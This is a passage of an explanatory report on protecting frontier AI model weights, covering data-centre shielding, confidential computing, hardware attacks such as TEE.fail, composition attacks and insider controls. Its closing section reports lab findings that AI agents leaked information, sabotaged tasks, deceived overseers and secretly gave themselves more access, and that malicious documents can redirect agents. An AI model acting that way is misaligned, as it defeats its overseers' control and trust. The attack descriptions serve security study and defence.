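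Meeting the full NSA specification would be harder. AI racks need strong airflow, heavy power cables and many optical fibres, and MIRI notes that each of these complicates a sealed enclosure. Thiergart and colleagues list how much shielding racks need as an open question. An industry panel whose conclusions Bastille published called radio shielding of data centres prohibitively expensive and argued that it tends to fail over time, because seals wear out and pipes and cables have to pass through the walls. The panel recommended monitoring for unauthorised radio signals instead. Bastille sells such monitoring, so the panel's view of shielding needs some caution. Monitoring would help to find a smuggled phone or transmitter, but it would not detect an attacker who only listens.

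### Why the draft starts with the slowest measures

Version 0.1 covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead. A company cannot quickly put a shielded shell around a working data centre, and chip makers have to include security features before they finish a design. The Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to, so the buildings and hardware must be ready beforehand.

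Version 0.1 of the draft leaves out much of what SL5 requires, so a company could follow all of it and still fall well short. It adds to an existing NIST catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use. Later versions will build on the US Defense Department's requirements for systems that hold secret information.

The timetable may also be too slow for the companies the standard is meant for. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, which would mean the danger arrives at about the same time as the defence. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, judges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI research is automated. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said the work needed to happen within one or two years and was probably already three years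 late.

Companies may not be able to do all of this themselves. They lack the government's powers to investigate staff, and the NSA's strongest certified encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors. The draft also lets a company's chief security officer or site manager certify its buildings, whereas government facilities need official accreditation. Thiergart and colleagues question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It would provide the least assurance against misuse by the company's leaders, since whoever signs the certificate works for them.

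Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, has proposed a much larger role for government. He writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can make full use of frontier AI while defending it against the most determined states. He wants the US government to own full-scale SL5 sites and run them with companies, much as it does with its national laboratories, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He would begin with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. These would let engineers test the design cheaply, and could also protect a model whose importance became clear only after training. Government ownership would solve some of the vetting and certification problems, but it would also give officials control of the most capable models.

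### How far ordinary data centres fall short

Ordinary AI data centres fall far short of this design. IAPS concluded, after consulting experts, that current facilities are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. AI chips are probably poorly defended against people who measure their emissions, and outside researchers have trouble checking because manufacturers keep the designs secret. The report also notes that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, so each data centre that opens without shielding or a separate space for an enclave makes SL5 more expensive to reach.

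In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She based this on her own contact with the companies, which do not publish their levels.

Meeting the usual security standards would not close the gap. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reviewed the most widely used ones and found that they were not written with AI training in mind. They mostly assume that an attacker crosses the perimeter, so they place inspection equipment there. In a training cluster, however, huge volumes of data move between the chips inside. The networks connecting the chips have no built-in point where a defender could inspect that traffic, and ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to keep up with it.

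The foundation also found weak protection for checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that a company saves so it can resume training after a failure. Checkpoints are portable and need the same protection as the finished weights. The management network, which operators use to control the machines remotely, is another weak point because an intruder there could spread through a whole cluster. Outside classified facilities, few standards require enough protection against electromagnetic leaks.

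The foundation thought the existing standards worked well in the places they were written for. It recommended starting from a proven set of controls and adding rules for AI, as Thiergart and colleagues did in the draft published the following month. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported a similar worry from Lava Labs, which concluded that companies were building AI data centres faster than they were securing them. Some systems in these centres were designed for trusted operators but now run work for unrelated customers.

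Operators also have practical reasons to resist stricter rules. When the security team shuts down suspect machines, expensive chips sit idle, and the foundation notes that this cost complicates any decision to contain an attack. Machines in the largest data centres already fail daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and one failure can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Repairs inside a weight enclave could take longer, since engineers could not run a new diagnostic program until it had passed testing and been signed.

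The companies' other complaints concern staffing. Thiergart reported that government clearances take too long for the industry and that many technical staff are not US citizens. She also thought that dividing staff into sealed groups, as intelligence agencies do, would slow research prohibitively. The draft addresses some of these complaints by replacing government clearances with private vetting and allowing quick experiments on the outer network, so that only work on the protected weights has to go through the slow process. Nobody has yet published a measurement of how much these rules would slow research.

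A company that adopted isolated networks and hardened buildings on its own would bear the whole cost while its competitors carried on as before. Nevo and IAPS both expect companies to spend too little on security because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Nevo points out that if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model to use in a future war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime.

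## Protecting weights inside the chip while a model runs

Many developers don't control the buildings their models run in. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral serve their models from chips in other companies' data centres (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026, *CloakLM*), and those companies own the servers, cables and locks. A developer can encrypt the weights on a disk or on their way across a network, so that a thief who copies them there can't use them without the key. But the machine has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, because methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a large model.

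The decrypted weights then stay exposed for a long time. An AI server has an ordinary processor, called the host, which runs the operating system. It also has several accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which do the model's arithmetic. At startup, the host sends the weights to the accelerators' memory over a connection called PCIe. The weights stay there unchanged while the service answers requests, which may number in the millions.

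Jain and colleagues reproduced an earlier attack on this memory, in which a modified driver reads it over the PCIe link whenever the link is idle, without interrupting the model. Forty-eight gigabytes can cross the link in about 45 seconds. The attacker then has to work out which piece belongs where, which is easier because standard software lays the weights out in long, orderly blocks. Jain and colleagues rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours, starting with the model's architecture and one known question and answer.

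### How confidential computing works on an AI chip

Developers can use confidential computing, one of RAND's SL4 measures, to protect the weights during this time. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets out what an accelerator would need to do to protect weights even from an intruder who controls the host:

1. The manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip, where the host can't read it. This key gives the chip an identity that no other chip can copy.
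2. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware (its built-in control software) that the manufacturer has signed. It also records a measurement, a short fingerprint of what it loaded, which would differ if anyone had changed the firmware. This is called measured boot.
3. The chip signs its measurements and sends them to whoever holds the weights. This is attestation. The recipient can confirm that a genuine chip is running approved firmware without trusting the host that passed the message on.
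4. If the measurements match the approved list, the owner of the weights releases the key that decrypts them, in a form only that chip can open.
5. The chip blocks the host from part of its memory and only then decrypts the weights there. The chip controls the block, so an intruder with full control of the host can't lift it.
6. Large models run on many chips at once. These chips authenticate each other directly and encrypt everything they exchange.
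7. The chip encrypts each answer before it leaves, and finishes doing so before it lets the host back into that memory.

The host only schedules work and moves encrypted data in and out, so a cloud company's administrator, or a hacker who has taken over the operating system, should see only encrypted data. An attacker could still compromise a machine after it passes attestation at startup, so the draft requires companies to keep repeating the attestation and to keep tamper-evident logs of the results. It also asks for physical tamper protection around the parts of the chip that hold unencrypted data.

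Attestation identifies the software on a machine, but the owner still has to judge whether that software is safe. An insider who got a program that leaks the weights onto the approved list would receive them through the normal process. The owner also has to trust the chip maker, which manages the keys by default in current systems, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews with more than 20 experts and officials.

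### What current products leave out

NVIDIA, which by one estimate supplies about 92 percent of AI accelerators, offers confidential computing on its Hopper and newer Blackwell chips. This encrypts data passing between the host and the GPU and prevents the cloud operator's software from accessing the GPU's protected memory. The weights in that memory are unencrypted, however. Jain and colleagues explain that the chip reads them at every step of producing an answer, so decrypting them each time would slow it prohibitively. Access rules keep out unauthorised software, but someone who bypassed them by probing the hardware or subverting the firmware could read the weights directly. This would be hard because the memory sits in the same package as the processor.

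The number of GPUs that can be protected together is another limit. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes listed confidential modes for a single Hopper or Blackwell GPU and a separate mode, Protected PCIe, for eight Hopper GPUs working together (NVIDIA, 2025). A Blackwell B200 has less than 200 gigabytes of memory, so the 3.6-terabyte model from the earlier examples would need about 20 of them. The largest protected group that Jain and colleagues mention is NVIDIA's rack-sized Vera Rubin NVL72. The confidential mode does not encrypt traffic between racks, and a single unprotected machine breaks the guarantee for the whole cluster.

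Thiergart and colleagues identify two deeper gaps. On Blackwell, the memory block in step 5 and the code checks depend on a protected environment on the host's processor (CPU), whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to control both. The commercial products are also not designed to resist physical attacks.

Confidential computing adds about 10 to 20 percent to response times, according to studies cited by Jain and colleagues, who give this as a reason most models in use today run without it.

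### Physical attacks on protected hardware

Vendors have long assumed that whoever runs the data centre will keep attackers away from the machines. Companies that build services on protected hardware have often argued that attacking it physically takes a laboratory and expensive equipment, and earlier research put the cost of the equipment for one such attack at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, did it for under $1,000. They built a device that sits between a server's memory and its CPU and records the traffic, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area that confidential computing creates.)

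The CPUs that Chuang and colleagues attacked encrypt what they write to memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker who watches for repeats can match encrypted values to known ones and work out a secret. On an Intel server that was fully updated and passed Intel's checks, the researchers recovered a key that attestation depends on. They could then sign false reports for a machine with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in another computer while running their own work unprotected.

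A thief could use this to steal weights at step 4. The owner would receive a valid-looking report and send the decryption key to a machine whose memory the thief could read. The attack did not require breaking the GPU's own defences, because the GPU's protection depended on the CPU's. Chuang and colleagues also recovered secret signing keys from a protected program on AMD's latest server processors, despite a feature called ciphertext hiding. AMD had added it to stop earlier software attacks of a similar type.

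Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail became public in October 2025. They worked on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory, whereas TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which current servers use. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

AMD replied that it planned no fix because physical attacks were out of scope. Intel likewise kept to its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope, according to its notice *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption on existing CPUs with an update, so the researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. NVIDIA learned of the findings in June 2025, acknowledged them and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack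 exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a well-guarded site. The parts fit within an amateur's budget on RAND's scale, but the attacker also has to open the server, fit the device and control the operating system without anyone noticing. A bribed technician could realistically do this, as could a state that can put pressure on the data centre's operator. Confidential computing therefore reduces the number of people who can copy the weights, but sites still need guards and two-person rules.

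Protection is much weaker for machines outside the developer's control. Gekker and colleagues suggest that confidential computing could let developers run secret models on a customer's own servers, or on equipment at an internet provider. The customer could then keep physical possession of the machine indefinitely, which is the situation the vendors exclude. Some blockchain companies already rely on protected hardware in strangers' hands. Chuang and colleagues report that since TEE.fail, several have begun checking that a machine is in a known secure location, or accepting only processors on a list. A frontier developer could do the same fairly easily, because it knows which machines it owns or rents. These checks would not stop an attacker who works at the approved site.

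Some attacks on attestation need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated (2026)* describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, AMD's current form of confidential computing. AMD ties a chip's attestation key to its firmware version so that a chip with old, flawed firmware can't pass as an updated one. The attack extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives these keys, so an attacker could produce a key for a version the chip isn't running. The paper demonstrates the full attack only on Milan, which is an older generation.

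### Relying less on the host

A compromised host could extract weights even from a chip with perfect attestation and memory isolation by combining individually harmless programs. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. Running a model involves a long series of small programs that copy, multiply or add blocks of numbers, and the host normally chooses their order and the data they act on. A compromised host might order an approved copying program to move a slice of the weights into the space reserved for answers. The chip would then encrypt the slice and send it to a customer account that the thief controls. Every program would have a valid signature. Thiergart and colleagues found no defence against this attack in current products.

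One remedy in their draft is to control the order in which programs run. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, does this in the accelerator's own firmware. It also lets the accelerator control access to its memory, so the owner no longer has to trust the CPU. The design deals with composition attacks and would also remove the dependence on the CPU that TEE.fail exploited. The other remedy is to approve only larger blocks of code. A company could do this without the chip maker's help, but it would be more work.

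Both remedies should be easiest to apply to a finished model that performs the same calculation for every request. Research calculations vary more, and Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether either remedy is practical for training or for studying a model's internal workings. Companies that want Ascend-CC's approach on commercial hardware would also have to persuade a vendor to build it in.

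### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM, a program by Jain and colleagues, is designed for a different threat, in which the host is trusted but attackers may be elsewhere, such as another customer of the same cloud or someone who has attached a device to the PCIe link. It loads the model's layers in random order, scatters the weights across the GPU's memory, and fills idle capacity on the link with harmless traffic. The software finds the weights using a private map of their locations, which an attacker who steals the raw contents of memory doesn't have.

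The program adds very little overhead. On three open models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters, Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in answering. Loading took 9 seconds longer for the smallest model and about 36 seconds longer for the largest. Each reshuffle of the memory took 1.5 to 3 seconds and had no noticeable effect on performance when done only once every 1,500 steps.

The evidence that CloakLM stops theft is weaker. With CloakLM running, the method that had rebuilt 11 gigabytes in eight hours could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. But an eight-hour test can't show that Jain and colleagues met their goal of making recovery of the model cost as much as training one from scratch, because a thief with a full copy of the memory could work on it for months. CloakLM also moves the weights in two-megabyte pages. At 16 bits per weight, each page holds about a million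 weights still in their original order. A thief with a 48-gigabyte copy would therefore have about 24,000 pages to put in order, and might find a faster way than trying one arrangement after another. Brown and colleagues easily undid a different rearrangement of the weights in their own single-layer test.

Jain and colleagues also tested CloakLM against an attacker who records traffic on the PCIe link. They lacked the hardware to record it, so they simulated the recording in software and tried to rebuild a small two-class classifier. The rebuilt classifier was about 90 percent accurate without CloakLM and about 50 percent accurate with it, which is no better than chance. CloakLM's extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which is probably too short for a security team to respond.

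Jain and colleagues state that an intruder who controls the host can read the map. CloakLM could be a useful addition to confidential computing, since it makes the unencrypted weights in GPU memory harder to use. On its own, it does not protect against the state hackers that concern Thiergart and colleagues, who would probably attack the host.

### A sealed module for the weights

Gekker and colleagues propose building a new hardware device called a secure weight module. Today's protected systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would combine storage and computation in one tamper-resistant box that has no operating system or drivers and accepts little besides requests to run the model. Banks and certificate authorities already keep encryption keys in similar sealed devices, called hardware security modules, but those contain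 fairly simple chips, while a weight module would need roughly a whole GPU.

Inside the box, the weights would go into memory that can be written only once. Fixed pathways would carry them to the computing units, with no route to the area that holds questions and answers. A separate monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything except valid steps of running a model, and the box would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has a given property, might also be feasible for a chip this simple, though it is probably impractical for a general-purpose GPU.

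No such module exists yet. Gekker and colleagues suggest a slowdown of less than 10 percent as a target, and they expect the custom chip to limit speed more than the security features do. They estimate that the complete device is several years from production. Leading firms told them that the casing alone could take 18 months to four years, because existing standards for tamper resistance were not written for attacks by states.

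The module would mainly protect finished models. Its store accepts weights only once, so it would not suit training, which changes them constantly. It would also not suit researchers looking for a backdoor, who need to examine the weights in detail. A rival could still collect the model's answers for distillation. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning less information with each answer, adding a little random noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they regard the problem as unsolved for many uses.

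The people they consulted ranked confidential computing fourth and the weight module eighth in importance among AI security priorities. Neither ranked in the top ten for cost-effectiveness.

### Whether developers use it

Several leading developers have endorsed confidential computing. OpenAI has called for extending it to AI accelerators, Anthropic has co-published a paper on using it to run models, and Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the highest-risk models. Gekker and colleagues, who list these statements, also describe two projects under way to bring confidential computing into live services, one by Microsoft with OpenAI and one by Amazon with Anthropic.

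None of this shows that any developer already runs its best models entirely under confidential computing. Gekker and colleagues describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Most current work covers only running models, although training involves equally sensitive material. Attestation also has no common format, so a company using AMD processors with NVIDIA accelerators needs a different check for each.

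Some of the remaining obstacles to confidential computing come from its secrecy. Security teams normally investigate a break-in by looking inside the affected machine, which the technology is designed to prevent. Gekker and colleagues report that companies lack monitoring tools that work within these limits and are unsure how to respond to an incident they can't inspect. If a developer adopted the technology before solving this problem, fewer people could steal its weights, but the developer would find it harder to tell whether someone was misusing the model.

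## Controlling employees and contractors who have legitimate access

Most security measures separate authorised people from everyone else, and a person with a valid login counts as authorised. Encrypted files open for that person's account. Attestation confirms that a machine is genuine, regardless of who is using it. The activity log shows an employee reading documents they are supposed to read. An insider is therefore already past most of the defences that an outside attacker would have to defeat.

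Linwei Ding had legitimate access to Google's network as a software engineer at the company. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he moved more than two thousand confidential pages from that network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large models. Over the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then began founding another.

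Two thousand pages of text, at three kilobytes a page, come to about six megabytes, too little for any egress limit to slow down. Google's controls did not stop an employee from sending secrets to a private account for about eleven months, and the Justice Department did not say which of them failed.

### Giving each person less access

The usual starting point is least privilege, which means each account can access only what its holder's job requires. For example, someone who studies how a model answers questions needs to send it questions but doesn't need to copy its weights. The rule is tedious to maintain because people change teams and keep their old permissions, and a busy manager finds it quicker to grant broad access than to work out exactly what a new colleague needs.

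Under time-limited access, nobody holds sensitive permissions permanently. An engineer requests them, gives a reason, and loses them automatically a few hours later. If 20 engineers have permanent access to a weights server, there are about 175,000 account-hours a year in which a stolen or misused login would work. If each of them needs the server for only four hours a month, time limits cut that to 960. This helps most against an outsider who has stolen a password. A dishonest engineer can still invent a reason, but doing so leaves a record of the request and the reason given.

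A case at Anthropic in April 2026 shows the risk of loose access at a contractor. Members of a private online group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public. Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with a guess about the model's location, based on information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had used the model continuously since its release, apparently not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

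Anthropic said it was investigating and, according to The Next Web, had seen no evidence that the access reached beyond the vendor's systems. The group could use a model, but nobody has reported that it obtained the weights. If a contractor's login and a guessed location were enough to get in, the missing control was a check that this person had permission to use this model. Monitoring also seems to have missed the group, since Anthropic responded publicly after a journalist asked questions.

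### Requiring a second person

Dual authorization is a rule, enforced by the system, that an action needs approval from two authorized people. Enforcement matters because staff can bypass a review process that the system does not enforce. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized modification to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each user's question. The company said the change broke its internal policies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. An employee had got round xAI's existing review process, and the company then promised safeguards to prevent staff from changing the prompt without a review.

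The change at xAI involved no theft, and users noticed it almost immediately because it was so crude. A subtler edit might have lasted much longer, and a disposition trained into the model's weights would be even harder to find.

Under the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, companies decide which actions require two people, with emphasis on those involving the protected models or their encryption keys. At least one of the two must come from the small group with the highest staff clearance. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule either with software that waits for a second approval or by splitting the key so that no one person holds all of it.

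Shamir's secret sharing, a common way to split a key, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. The system picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It then gives three custodians one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can work out the line and find the key, which is the value of y at x = 0. One point alone fits every possible key, because a line through it can have any slope. Real systems use very large numbers and do the arithmetic with remainders, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key. A more complicated curve can require more custodians. Three points determine a parabola, for example, so recovering a key hidden in one takes three custodians.

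Splitting a key in this way also prevents one person from withholding it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who used his legitimate access to deny the city administrative control over parts of its network. If any two of five custodians can rebuild a key, the other four can still do so when one refuses to cooperate.

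A two-person rule protects less as the number of custodians grows. Suppose that each custodian has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. Among 30 custodians, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 26 percent, but the chance that at least two are is under 4 percent. Among 100 custodians, the chance that at least two are corrupt rises to about 26 percent, so the two-person rule is no safer than letting any one of 30 custodians act alone. The real odds are worse, because a spy service that recruits one custodian may also look for a second.

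Two corrupt custodians still need to be assigned to the same request. The US government's catalogue of security controls, on which the draft builds, advises companies to consider rotating approval duty to reduce collusion. If the system picks the second approver at random from the other 29 custodians, a thief with one accomplice has about a 3 percent chance of being paired with them, and every failed attempt shows the request to an honest colleague.

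An honest colleague can also approve a bad request because they are tired, trust the friend who is asking, or don't understand the code. Splitting a key between colleagues doesn't prevent this, and the full key still has to exist somewhere when it is used. If it is put together on an ordinary server, whoever controls that server can copy it. Rebuilding the key inside a protected chip, of the kind that confidential computing provides, is safer. A company must also decide what happens in an emergency, when waiting for a second person could do damage.

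### Keeping records that the insider can't change

Logs are useful against insiders only if the people they record can't edit them. System administrators are the difficult case because the logs are usually stored on machines they run.

One way to detect tampering with logs is to chain the entries together. Each new entry includes a fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so a changed entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. An administrator with full control could recalculate the whole chain, so the system has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to a machine run by a separate team. If someone later rewrites those entries, the recalculated fingerprint won't match the copy. Chaining doesn't reveal actions that the system never recorded, and somebody still has to read the logs.

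### Watching for misuse

OpenAI had records of one of its engineers' activities in 2026, but seems to have understood their significance only afterwards. On 30 September, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) names the accused as Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Security cameras had filmed him on several dates near the room, where he had no authority to attend meetings. He had also searched the company's internal systems for executives' calendars and meeting rooms, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. On 5 October he went back and inspected the area around the television,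 and security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left in another room.

OpenAI staff found the first device during a routine check of the room, and the company believed someone had installed it only two days earlier. Prosecutors have since said that Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September and that his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which cites the Financial Times. Two days is only 48 hours, so most of the recording must have happened before the date OpenAI gave for the installation.

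Prosecutors also say he uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed a confidential partnership document. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that many of the recordings involved what prosecutors called possible trade secrets. OpenAI said it had no sign that he took model weights, source code or customer data, according to HuffPost Greece.

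None of these allegations has gone to trial. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer and say the government has produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence. He is charged with illegal interception, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and in November the judge questioned whether he should stay in custody without evidence of a more serious crime.

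Least privilege would have helped here too. Prosecutors say he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI work tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Such a tool makes this information easy to find if it can search everyone's calendars and messages, rather than only those the person asking is allowed to read.

An insider programme is meant to combine clues like these. The programme in the SL5 draft includes information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security staff, who can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. Personnel records matter because some kinds of insider crime tend to follow visible trouble at work, such as long-running resentment or conflicts with colleagues.

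Most people who show warning signs are not criminals. In a company of 5,000 people with five wrongdoers, an alarm that flags 90 percent of the wrongdoers and 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 54 people, around 50 of them innocent. Investigators can use alarms to decide where to look, but a company that treated each one as proof would mostly punish innocent people.

### Closing access when people leave

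When someone resigns, the company has to close their accounts, collect their devices and change any shared passwords or keys they knew. It also needs to review their past uploads. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, Ding downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer. Closing his Google login on his last day would not have prevented the theft, since the files had left the network months earlier. A review of his uploads might have found them, and sooner if the company had done one every few months.

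Contractors' access is harder to control than employees', because the developer may not know when a vendor's employee changes jobs. The safest arrangement is for a contractor's access to expire on a fixed date unless someone at the developer renews it.

### The SL5 draft's five staff levels

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how close it comes to the protected models and critical infrastructure. The company reviews these assignments every year. The obligations grow stricter with each level, and the table gives the main differences.

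| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Background disclosure form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Deeper than SenL-1 | As SenL-1 | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper again | More intensive | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
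| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the person and their references | More intensive again | Accept dual authorization; give notice of travel |
| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | As SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on sealed-off systems | Special custodian procedures; restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. A promotion to a more sensitive job, or a warning sign from monitoring, immediately triggers a new check.

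Two SenL-5 staff must always be present in a Red Zone, the hardened area around the isolated network. This rule is separate from dual authorization, and its purpose is to ensure that nobody can open a server or attach a device unseen. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting repair engineers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs everything they do.

Keeping two people in one zone around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or eight to nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. Red Zones include offices connected to the isolated network, so a researcher who works in one of those offices every day needs either the highest clearance, SenL-5, or a permanent escort. A company with hundreds of such researchers could end up with hundreds of SenL-5 staff, while some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people.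 The company could deny most SenL-5 staff access to the weights, but then the clearance would mean less than its name suggests.

The levels also depend on access to models and infrastructure, whereas Alfozan is accused of collecting conversations. He was an engineer on a product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*, and that job might well have been given a low level. Gioino (2026) reported in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* that, according to the FBI, he and two family members had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. The draft would require notice of travel only at SenL-4 and above. A dishonest employee might lie anyway, but a false statement would give investigators something to check.

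### What companies have committed to

In the May 2025 version of its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic promised robust controls against employees without access to the systems that process model weights. The standard excluded employees who had such access or could request it temporarily, as well as insiders compromised by a state. The excluded group includes the people best placed to copy the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures did include two-person approval for access to the weights, which would hinder a dishonest employee, but the company did not claim they would stop one. RAND's SL2 benchmark also leaves out insiders, so a company can meet a published security level and still have little protection against its own staff.

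Other commitments are ordinary workplace rules. OpenAI forbids employees to use non-public information in outside financial markets, and in February 2026 it dismissed someone for breaking that rule on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, also describes an analysis in which the data firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, all tied to events at OpenAI. In the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of more than $309,000.

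Nobody has shown that OpenAI staff owned the Polymarket accounts that placed the suspicious bets, and the company did not publish details of the trades it punished. The information involved was probably as little as a launch date, which an employee can remember and use from a phone at home. Limiting how many people know the date is about the only way to prevent this. The bets came to light because Polymarket runs on a public ledger that anyone can search. A foreign intelligence officer would pay for the same information somewhere less visible.

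### What the controls cost

Every control here takes up staff time. Engineers wait for approvals, and colleagues stop work to grant them. Least privilege requires researchers to request each piece of data they need, and those working on an unfamiliar problem may not know in advance which data will matter. Letting staff experiment more freely on weaker models, as the SL5 draft allows, reduces the delay.

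Privacy law limits how closely a company can watch its staff. Thiergart and colleagues list employee monitoring in California and Illinois as an open question, naming California's laws on personal data and background investigations and Illinois's law on biometric data. Several leading developers are based in San Francisco, so California's laws affect companies the draft is meant for.

Monitoring can also discourage people from raising concerns. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers who had handled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three worked on safety and were accused of sharing confidential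 information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company may have been within its rights, but employees who notice something wrong and have no trusted channel for reporting it have now seen that taking it outside the company can lead to dismissal.

Foreign-born staff are likely to face more suspicion than others. Ding's thefts were meant to benefit China, and Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, so managers may be tempted to screen by nationality. Companies that treated the industry's many non-US staff as suspects would lose people they need and miss everyone else a foreign service might recruit. Rules such as reporting foreign contacts also burden some staff more than others, since an engineer with parents in Shanghai might have to report a weekly phone call while one born in Ohio might only file an occasional form. The draft does not settle how to screen non-US citizens, or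 staff in foreign offices, to an equivalent standard.

Private companies may vet people using only records that the law lets an employer see. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels as the closest a private firm can come to government clearance, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from government agencies or new legal powers.

Government vetting doesn't guarantee trustworthiness either. Robert Hanssen at the FBI, who hid his activities for decades, and Ana Montes at the Defense Intelligence Agency both had authorised access to highly classified information. Both appear in Pistillo and colleagues' list of insider cases. Stronger vetting would remove some bad candidates, but it can't replace controls designed on the assumption that a trusted person will eventually prove untrustworthy.

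### AI agents with staff permissions

Companies and governments now give AI agents logins, files and the power to run commands, and Pistillo and colleagues argue that this makes them insiders. They count accidental as well as deliberate harm. In laboratory tests, models have leaked information, sabotaged tasks, deceived their overseers and secretly given themselves more access, though Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests don't show how a model will behave in real use. Most insider programmes define an insider as a person and so don't clearly apply to software, even though AI models already run on classified US military networks. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and blocking harmful actions as they happen. They go too far in calling the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one.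 A company can record everything an agent does without invading anyone's privacy, and can test it thousands of times before deploying it, which it can't do with an engineer. But a malicious document can redirect an agent, and thousands of copies may share the same flaw. Dual authorization by two copies of one model therefore offers little more protection than approval by one copy, so at least one approver should be a person, or at least a different model.

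## Protecting research methods that are small enough to remember

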